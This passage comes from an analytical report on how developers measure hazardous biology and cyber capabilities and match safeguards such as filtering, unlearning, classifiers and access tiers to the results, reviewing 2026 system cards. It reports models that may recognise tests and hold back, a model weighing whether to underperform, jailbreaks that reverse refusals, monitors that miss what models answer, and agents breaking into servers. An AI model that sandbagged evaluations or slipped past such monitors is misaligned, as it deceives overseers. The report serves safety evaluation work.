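Developers can limit this upward creep by adding a fixed comparison. One option is to use models from a set date, as Anthropic does when it measures help with novel weapons against 2023 models. Another is to set an absolute ceiling on capability. Wallace and colleagues' comparison with o3 was close to a ceiling, because a model that performed no better than o3 was probably below "High" capability. OpenAI now places its leading models at "High" in biology, so an open model that matched them would exceed a ceiling set below "High", however small its marginal risk.

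Once another company has published a model above the ceiling, a developer that respects the ceiling gives up the benefits of releasing its own model and prevents little harm. A ceiling works much better if all the main developers of open-weight models accept it, but they are spread across countries with different laws.

For abilities that are already public, the remaining protections lie outside the model. RAND's strategy includes screening customers who order materials for biological weapons, tracing attacks to those responsible, and responding quickly to outbreaks. These measures can still work against someone with a private copy of the model without safeguards, but RAND finds that several of its proposals would be ineffective if the United States adopted them alone.

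## Matching the baseline result to an intervention

A developer who has measured a baseline can choose among the five interventions by answering these questions in order:

1. Is the refusal-corrected baseline clearly below the threshold?
2. Is the hazardous knowledge entangled with useful knowledge?
3. Will the developer release the weights?
4. Who needs the knowledge for legitimate work?
5. Is there still time to pretrain the model on different data?

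An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, a model with very little knowledge of dangerous biology needs only light safeguards, no matter who uses it.

"Threshold" here means a test score the developer has chosen in advance as a warning sign, like OpenAI's indicative thresholds. A baseline is clearly below the threshold only if its whole 95% confidence interval is. Otherwise, the developer should go on to the other questions. The developer should check the scores on individual topics as well as the average. If the model's weights are public, the developer should use the score the model reaches after tampering.

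The developer can measure entanglement with a trial removal, either by training a small model on filtered data or by applying unlearning to a copy of the real model. Knowledge counts as separable if removing it barely lowers the benign scores.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes access tiers based on how risky a tool is and how well users can show that their purpose is legitimate. If only a few hundred specialists need a dangerous technique, a developer can vet them individually, but that would be impractical for a subject that every medical student studies.

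### What a low baseline permits

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. Under this policy, a company may treat a model as safe to develop and deploy, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

- The model scores below set limits on general tests, such as mathematics and programming, which place it behind the best models of early 2024.
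- On inexpensive tests of hazardous abilities, it scores well below both those models and human experts.
- The company has not given it special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in, but provides reference scores. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a company would set its limit well below 57.4%.

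The condition on general ability is a useful check on the hazard score. If a model programs and reasons as well as the leading models but does badly on hazardous biology, the evaluators may have failed to draw out its knowledge. Even if the score is accurate, the model could probably use a hazardous document effectively if someone gave it one.

A model that meets all three conditions needs no special safeguards under the template. Refusal training is still worth adding because it takes little effort. The company must also keep watching for change by forecasting how much more computation would take its models past the limits and by consulting an outside auditor every three to six months.

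Once a model fails any of the conditions, the company has to run a much fuller evaluation. It repeats this evaluation for any model trained with at least four times as much effective computation as the last one evaluated. It also repeats it at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. If the company can't rule out a hazardous capability, it must add the required safeguards or stop development and deployment until it can.

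Models have improved so much since early 2024 that few new general-purpose models are likely to qualify as low-risk under these limits. For companies at the frontier, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a separate template, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### The decision table

The table applies the five questions. Every row after the first assumes that the baseline is not clearly below the threshold.

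| Situation | Intervention | What would change the choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline clearly below the threshold | Refusal training and scheduled retests | A retest whose interval reaches the threshold | Judgement |
| Separable knowledge, public weights, pretraining still to come | Filtering, then release if the model stays below the threshold after an attack | Retraining that restores the hazardous score | Experiments on small models |
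| Separable knowledge, public weights planned, pretraining finished | Keep the weights private, or pretrain again on filtered data | An unlearning method that survives a large retraining attack | Experiments on unlearning; judgement on withholding |
| Entangled knowledge, public weights planned | Keep the weights private | A removal method that spares useful knowledge, or proof that the release adds very little danger | Experiments on tampering; judgement on withholding |
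| Separable knowledge that few users need, hosted model, pretraining still to come | Filtering, refusals and a narrow classifier | Web search that restores the missing knowledge | Experiments on each part; judgement on the combination |
| Separable knowledge that few users need, hosted model, pretraining finished | Unlearning, refusals and a narrow classifier | Benign scores that fall, or knowledge that returns after retraining | Experiments on open models; judgement on commercial ones |
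| Hosted model, knowledge that identifiable professionals need | Refusals and a classifier for the public, with an access tier for verified users | Vetting that admits the wrong people or excludes too many of the right ones | Experiments on classifiers; judgement on access |
| Hosted model, knowledge that many ordinary users need | Refusals and a narrow classifier, with fallback to a weaker model | A weaker model that reaches the threshold itself | Experiments on classifiers; judgement on fallback |

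The experimental evidence is strongest on which interventions fail. Several teams have reversed refusals and unlearning with few resources, so the advice not to rely on either for a downloadable model is well supported. The evidence for filtering is also good, but only for small models.

Access tiers rest almost entirely on judgement, since nobody can run a trial in which real terrorists apply for an account. The threshold is also a judgement, and a developer could move a model from one row to another by changing the threshold by ten points, without learning anything new about the model.

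### Four invented models

Suppose a developer uses a 200-question short-answer test on hazardous biology, with a threshold of 40%. The developer also has a test on benign biology in the same format. The numbers below are invented, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Hazardous score | Hazardous score in trial removal | Benign score in trial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a small hosted model | 22% (16–28%) | No trial | No trial |
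| Birch, which the developer hasn't pretrained yet and plans to release openly | 58% (51–65%), from its predecessor | 45% → 27% | 66% → 64% |
| Cedar, a hosted model popular with biologists | 64% (57–71%) | 64% → 41% | 78% → 57% |
| Dogwood, a hosted model due out in three weeks | 30% (24–36%) overall, 82% (74–90%) on one technique | 82% → 27% on that technique | 74% → 72% |

**Alder** needs only refusal training and scheduled retests. Its whole interval is below the threshold, so the developer can skip the removal trial.

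**Birch** is a good candidate for filtering. The developer trained two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and found that filtering lowered hazardous ability by 18 points and benign ability by 2. The developer therefore filters the full training set. The finished model scores 26% on the hazardous test, and 31% (25–37%) after the developer's own experts retrain it on hazardous papers, so the developer can release the weights. If the retrained model had scored 36%, the interval would have reached 43% and the developer would have had to keep the weights private. The result also depends on how hard the experts tried. A real attacker needs few resources to retrain the model, so a token attempt would be weak evidence that the weights are safe to release.

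**Cedar**'s hazardous knowledge is entangled with its benign knowledge. Unlearning would lower its hazardous score by 23 points and its benign score by 21, and the model would still be above the threshold. The developer therefore keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and adds refusals and a classifier. In testing, the classifier blocks 0.1% of general traffic but 12% of questions from working biologists, so the developer creates an access tier for verified laboratories. For everyone else, an older model that scores 28% (22–34%) on the same hazardous test answers blocked questions.

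**Dogwood** looked safe on average, but the developer noticed that it did unusually well on a handful of questions about one technique, and wrote 100 more to check. Pretraining again would take months, and few users need the technique, so the developer chooses unlearning. After being retrained on related facts that aren't in the test, a copy of the unlearned model scores 30% (21–39%) on the technique. That is only just good enough, so the developer also adds a narrow classifier.

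Cedar would have scored much lower if the developer had tested only the safety-trained version and counted refusals as wrong answers. Suppose that version answers 62 questions correctly, gets 38 wrong and refuses 100. Its score would be 31% (25–37%), which is clearly below the threshold, so the developer would have released its most hazardous model with refusal training alone, the same protection as Alder. Excluding refusals raises the score to 62% (52–72%), which is clearly above the threshold. The helpful-only version's score of 64% supports this higher figure.

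### Weighing harm avoided against cost

A safeguard is worth adding if the harm it prevents is greater than the legitimate use it blocks plus the cost of running it. In Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the expected harm in a year is:

Expected harm = number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up an attacker's time. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 questions and can ask ten a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days, and anyone willing to spend only a month will give up before finishing. The developer can estimate the extra time by paying testers to attack the system, but has to rely on experts to estimate the number of attempts and the damage.

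In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, leading models stayed closed and resisted jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

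The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying that by 100,000 deaths gives at least 850 expected deaths avoided per year. If the developer values each death avoided at $10 million, the full set of measures is worth $8.5 billion a year.

One company's classifier would provide only part of this benefit. Suppose it costs $30 million to run and wastes ten hours a year for each of 20,000 biologists, whose time is worth $60 an hour. The total cost is $42 million, so the classifier is worthwhile if it provides at least 0.5% of the whole reduction. But if it also delayed a medicine and 100 people died as a result, the cost would rise by $1 billion and the classifier would have to provide about 12%. So the result depends heavily on whether false alarms merely annoy researchers or delay important work.

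The harm estimate is also very uncertain. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

The calculation is more reliable for comparing two safeguards, because the same uncertain estimate applies to both. Suppose an access tier for Cedar saved biologists time worth $9 million and cost $4 million in vetting. The developer could prefer it without knowing the chance of an epidemic, provided that the vetting let through very little extra misuse.

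### How much protection layers add

Suppose a hosted model has a classifier that misses 2% of hazardous requests, and the model itself fails to refuse 10%. If the two fail independently, 2% × 10%, or 0.2%, of hazardous requests get an answer. But if the model answers every request the classifier misses, 2% get an answer, the same as with the classifier alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

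Share that gets through = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With failure rates of 2% and 10%, the share of cases in which both layers fail is 0.2% + 4.2% × ρ. A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the share, from 0.2% to 0.62%. The share reaches its maximum of 2% at a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation can't go any higher because the two layers fail at different rates.

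Adding more safeguards doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, which is no better than having one safeguard.

There is good evidence that refusals and classifiers share weaknesses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitoring systems on 647 harmful requests, each in several wordings. The monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. Both the model and the monitors relied partly on how openly harmful a request sounded, so they tended to miss the same ones. The requests covered many kinds of harm, and the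 gap may be larger or smaller for biology.

Even the smallest gap matters. Suppose the model refuses 90% of hazardous requests, and the classifier misses 1% of those but 11% of the requests that the model answers. The classifier's overall miss rate is still 2%, and it catches refused requests only 1.1 times as often as answered ones. But 10% × 11%, or 1.1%, of hazardous requests now get through, over five times the 0.2% expected if the model's and classifier's failures were independent. A developer should therefore measure a classifier on the requests that the model answers. Training can narrow the gap. After Karne retrained one monitor on reworded versions of the same requests, it caught 89% of answered requests, up from 24%.

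Layers that work in different ways are more likely to fail separately, and Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends choosing safeguards on this basis. Filtering and unlearning complement a classifier because they don't depend on recognising a dangerous request. Screening by DNA suppliers is more independent still, since it applies even to people who never used the model. The taxonomy also notes that outright refusals may prompt malicious users to vary their approach and become harder to detect. For some requests, quiet monitoring might work better.

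### Verifying that the intervention worked

The developer should decide what the safeguards have to achieve before testing them. This is the first of five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer then lists the planned safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

After filtering or unlearning, the developer repeats the baseline assessment under the same conditions. The developer then retrains a copy of the model and tests it again, as *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) does with WMDP.

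The helpful-only score is worth measuring again before release, even if the developer has added only refusals, classifiers or access tiers, because any later training may have made the model more capable than it was when the developer chose the safeguards.

Next, the developer tests each layer with the others switched off. Some layers need a special test setup. For example, if a company bans its testers' accounts, the testers spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty to their results. A separate team can measure how long it takes to get a new account.

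Tests of individual safeguards can't replace a test of the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a small, older model. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, attacks on the combined system succeeded more often than predicted from the individual results. The system also refused 83% of harmless requests on one test, compared with the predicted 60%. If the developer offers several versions, each needs its own test. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on every major configuration, including its false alarms.

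Confirming a very low failure rate takes a lot of testing. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. To support a claim that at most 0.2% of hazardous requests get through, the developer would need about 1,500 attempts with no successes. Even then, the claim would cover only attacks like those tested.

Finally, the developer should write down in advance which results would change its decision. For the four invented models, the rules might be:

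- **Alder:** add a classifier if the interval in any retest reaches 40%.
- **Birch:** keep the weights private if the interval after retraining reaches 40%.
- **Cedar:** restrict public access if testers find a reliable jailbreak that the developer can't fix within a month, and revise the access tier if it blocks more than 5% of verified biologists' questions.
- **Dogwood:** delay the release if the interval for the dangerous technique reaches 40% after retraining, unless the classifier passes the stricter tests set for Cedar.

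The one-month limit for Cedar comes from the example by Clymer and colleagues, who simulated a sudden and complete failure of a model's safeguards. The estimated risk took three months to pass the risk threshold because the attackers they had in mind needed a long time to carry out their plans. If an attacker could do serious damage within days, a month would be far too long, and the developer would have to be ready to cut off access immediately.

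## How published system cards justify their safeguards

Developers seldom publish rules like these before they test a model. They usually explain a decision in the system card after making it, and a reader has to work out how much the test results mattered.

A reader can check how a system card justifies its safeguards by tracing five things: which version of the model the company tested, what it found, how the finding compares with the threshold, which safeguards the company chose, and what risk it thinks remains. Any of these steps can be weak. Testing the safety-trained version gives a poor baseline, even if the test is thorough. Even an excellent baseline is little help if nobody has said what score would count as dangerous. The reader can also ask whether a different result would have led to different safeguards. If not, the baseline didn't affect the choice.

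### Claude Opus 4

For its 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used question sets, longer virology tasks, expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model) and the trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had only 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The participants used a version of Claude without safeguards, so the trial measured a baseline.

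Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3, its package of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights, because it could not rule out the level of uplift that required them.

The threshold is the weak step in the argument. Ho and Berg observed that it may have been above the highest possible score in the trial. If so, no result could have crossed it, and the company had to judge whether a lower score was worrying enough to act on.

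Few companies had evidence of this kind. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded no human uplift trials for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

### The close decision on Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, and the CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with new ones.

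The CB-1 decision was nearly automatic because Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models and would classify Mythos 5 the same way "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The automated results were mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 scored by its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, and kept the protections. Keeping them was sensible, but it is hard to see what score on these tests would have changed the safeguards.

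Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence that it had reached CB-2 came from a tabletop exercise. Six teams, each with one PhD-level biologist and one expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

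If generalists with Mythos 5 can match specialists, the model may be replacing scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 describes. But with only six teams, three of them generalist, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (4 of the 20 possible arrangements). Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it.

Two other findings pointed towards CB-2. Mythos 5 scored highest on a test of predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble, and stayed reliable when given misleading data that worsened other models' predictions. Expert red-teamers described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

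Anthropic gave more weight to two limitations of the model. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to go along with a user's plan even after identifying flaws in it. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also noted that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch. The evidence therefore does not show whether those designs would work.

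Another source of doubt is that the red-teaming and uplift trials used an earlier helpful-only version, while the tabletop exercise and the automated CB-2 tests used the final model. Anthropic expected the two versions to be about equally capable but did not compare them directly. It also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes considered whether to refuse or underperform. Anthropic thought this made no significant difference, but the decision was close enough that even a small underestimate of the model's capabilities could matter.

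### Why Anthropic added safeguards anyway

CB-2 concerns replacing a scarce specialist. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed, which a model can do without replacing a specialist. It also wrote that "world-class human expert substitution may now be possible in a few areas". It therefore gave Fable 5 broad biology classifiers with a fallback to an Opus model, and reserved Mythos 5's biological abilities for vetted users.

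In the best biology example of a baseline driving a choice, Anthropic found evidence of a new ability and extended its classifiers to research that the older ones had allowed. The formal threshold did not require this change, and someone who read only the CB-2 finding would not have expected it. In the launch announcement, however, Anthropic wrote more loosely that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

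Anthropic rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". It was most open about the risk from states, saying that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this.

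The new safeguards would not prevent misuse of stolen model weights, because a thief could run the model without them. Preventing theft depends on Anthropic's security, which the company kept at the existing ASL-3 level.

### Claude Opus 5 and the value of an exact finding

Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capability. The Anthropic card lists the protections that follow:

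- classifiers that check exchanges as they happen;
- controls on who can get an exemption from the classifiers;
- a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, and intelligence on threats;
- ways of responding quickly to new jailbreaks;
- security against theft of the weights.

The company applied the same list to Mythos 5. In the Opus 5 card, it also argues that once the necessary mitigations are in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential", and that it may therefore discuss the question in less detail.

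This is right for a single yes-or-no decision. If Anthropic would apply the CB-1 protections either way, a long trial to settle the question would not change what it does, and the experts could spend their time on CB-2.

The argument is weaker as a reason to measure less. No safeguard is perfect, so the remaining risk depends on what someone could do after getting past it. A model barely above CB-1 and one far above it might have identical classifiers, but jailbreaking the second would be much more dangerous. The company also needs a good measurement to know when protections designed for one level are no longer enough, or when it could safely relax them.

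The CB-2 decision on Opus 5 shows how much can depend on limited testing. Anthropic ran only automated tests, without red-teaming or uplift trials, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, though the results did not clearly show this.

| Test | Level Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.802 |
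| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.872 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' screening, targets out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 7 |

Opus 5 was ahead on three of the four. Some of this lead may be an artefact, because Anthropic reported Opus 5's highest score from several versions, while the Mythos 5 scores came from the earlier helpful-only version. Chance could also explain the three-point gap on the Virology Capabilities Test, since each score has a margin of error of about five points if Anthropic used all 322 questions.

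To show that Mythos 5 was nevertheless stronger, Anthropic described a small experiment. It asked each model to run a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 designs. In the other, it delivered none because, Anthropic says, it got stuck checking its own work.

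That weakness is believable, and short tests would miss it. But the experiment had only three runs, one by Mythos 5 and two by Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. The conclusion matters because Opus 5 got the same level of biological protection as Opus 4.8, not the broad classifiers on Fable 5, and later became the model that answers the biology requests Fable 5 blocks. If Opus 5 is really about as capable as Mythos 5, sending those requests to it provides very little protection.

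### Cyber scores and cyber safeguards

Anthropic's cybersecurity decisions follow the baseline more closely. The Anthropic figures below come from ExploitBench and count complete exploits, which let the attacker run any code.

| Model | Complete exploits | How Anthropic treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | Safeguards similar to those on earlier Opus models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | Answers the cyber requests that Fable 5 blocks |
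| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | Fable 5's safeguards, with one exception |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 | Strict classifiers for the public (as Fable 5), looser rules for vetted users |

Anthropic says it gave Opus 5 safeguards similar to Fable 5's because Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5. If Opus 5 had scored about the same as Opus 4.8, its safeguards would presumably have been lighter.

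As an exception, Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form of a program. Anthropic allowed this to help its coding customers write more secure software. The model still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, a kind of search that attackers carry out more often. Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic therefore used both the hazard and the benefit in the baseline to decide what to allow.

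It could do this partly because the results needed little interpretation. An increase from 2 working exploits to 99 is a direct change in what the model can do to software, while the rise from 0.47 to 0.59 on virology questions between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is harder to translate into a practical ability.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer finding that a model had crossed a threshold. The company first announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". After several more weeks of testing, it concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

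A model meets OpenAI's criteria for this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score reflected contamination, so it also relied on other evidence. While working on OpenAI's newer benchmark of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

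This evidence is much closer to the threshold than anything in the biology cards, because Astra successfully attacked real software. OpenAI still had to extrapolate, because the threshold concerns "many" systems and a model working without human help, whereas Astra attacked one browser and one operating system in assessments that experts set up.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened its protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), these included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model did internally, including its chain of thought. In the company's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share answered by about four-fifths. OpenAI first opened advanced cyber work to a small group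 of testers and planned wider access for defenders later.

The baseline accounted for only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back some larger training runs for longer, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. A reader can't tell how much of the delay came from Astra's test results and how much from that incident.

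Anthropic uses a different threshold and reached a different conclusion about its own model. Although thezvi describes ExploitBench as essentially saturated by Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model could not "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously" in the sense its policy requires. Both companies may have applied their definitions correctly, so a rating of "Critical" at one and "not crossed" at the other does not necessarily mean the first company's model is more dangerous.

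### What would have changed the decision

As with Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept Fable 5's biological safeguards on Fable 5.1.

For Mythos 5.2, the company ran another exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth elements. thezvi quotes the main results:

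- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished in the time without the model.
- Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No team, with this model or an earlier one, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The first finding depends on the participants' own impressions, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without help. The second suggests progress since Opus 5.5 but can't show progress since Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's 72.5 days came from a different task. The low feasibility scores are the best argument against CB-2. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

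thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered it. The commentator worries that each model will look like a modest improvement on the last, and that the method will miss the point at which the improvements add up to something new. This is a fair criticism. Anthropic could have said in advance, for instance, that it would treat a model as CB-2 if half the teams scored at least 7 for feasibility. That number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company kept to it.

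Outsiders can challenge a company's finding more easily when the threshold includes a number. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, is for AI to double the pace of the company's progress. thezvi reports that the Mythos 5.2 card estimates a speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic therefore could not rule out a doubling. Shortly after the release, the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders could not challenge the CB-2 finding in the same way, because there is no figure to compare with the result.

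Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Before comparing two cards, a reader has to check that both used the same version of the policy.

Anthropic now requires the safeguards it added for Mythos 5 as a condition of release, even when a model stays below CB-2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. But Anthropic has also adjusted these safeguards for reasons unrelated to hazard. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company sharply cut Fable 5's biology blocks to reduce false alarms. The model's weights, and therefore its baseline, had not changed.

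### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology, the same biology rating as its other leading models. According to thezvi, the model's scores fell slightly on the tests for "High" and rose slightly on those for "Critical". Outside evaluators disagreed about what had changed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

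thezvi's preferred explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators also used different tests, and a model can improve at one kind of task while getting worse at another. The same problem affects Anthropic's results. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

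The notable changes to GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards came from testing the safeguards, not from a new biology baseline. OpenAI adjusted how the model refuses high-risk requests after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well than before. thezvi says this only partly solved the problem. thezvi also quotes OpenAI as saying that it is beginning to prepare for Critical capability in biology by working through four representative scenarios. Preparing before models reach that threshold is a good use of an uncertain baseline, since safeguards take time to build.

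### Filtering and unlearning in the cards

The cards give far less detail about removing knowledge than about controlling its use. For both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic describes its training data with the same phrase: "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text, but classification could mean removing hazardous biology or just spam. Anthropic has published experiments on filtering out weapons-related text, but a reader can't tell from this description whether it filtered these two models' training data that way, or how any such filtering affected their scores.

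The list of CB-1 protections does not include unlearning for either model. Anthropic gives no reason there, but it may want to keep selling the knowledge that unlearning would remove. Vetted biologists pay for Mythos because it provides knowledge that Fable withholds. The two models share the same weights, so unlearning would remove that knowledge from both unless Anthropic maintained a second set.

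In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions the composition of its pretraining data as a way to improve the model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended), not as a way to address hazardous knowledge.

Leaving out specialised training is the closest measure to removal that Anthropic describes in detail. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi says this kind of restraint is partly why the model is less dangerous than Mythos 5. Opus 5 still produced 99 complete exploits. Its cyber skill probably came from improved general programming ability, which a developer could hardly leave out of a model meant for programmers.

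### What the cards leave out

Some developers publish much less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts that model's 150-page card with Google's brief account of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which often described a test and what Google had learned in general terms without giving the result. Anthropic also did this in several places. Withholding details can be justified in biology, since a precise account of where a model succeeds could guide an attacker. But without a result, readers can't follow the argument past its first step and have to trust that the company drew the right conclusion.

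The STREAM reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues can be used to check the cards that do give results. For a test of RNA sequence design, the Mythos 5 card gives most of the details listed in STREAM. Anthropic ran the final model eight times and gave it tools, two hours of computing and a million tokens. It also published the spread of scores and compared them with those of 57 people.

Results on the same test also depended on how the model was elicited. In a second set-up, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a 24-hour budget, two million tokens and graded reports of earlier attempts by another model. Its scores rose on every measure but one. The first set-up allows a fairer comparison with the human participants, who had two or three hours and no earlier attempts to study. However, the second is more relevant to CB-2 because it better indicates what a well-resourced team could get from the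 model.

The Opus 5 card is harder to check because Anthropic does not say in the virology results which version of the model produced each top score. A reader comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 needs this information, since the helpful-only version might have scored highest on some tests and the final version on others.

GovAI recommends that developers report on every major configuration, including its false alarms. Such reporting would help readers judge decisions like the one Anthropic made when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic explained in its system card that it had put the new classifiers' coverage ahead of their precision so that it could release the model sooner. To judge that trade-off, readers would need two figures for Fable 5 and for each version offered to vetted users: the share of hazardous requests that got through, and the share of working biologists' questions that the classifiers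 blocked.
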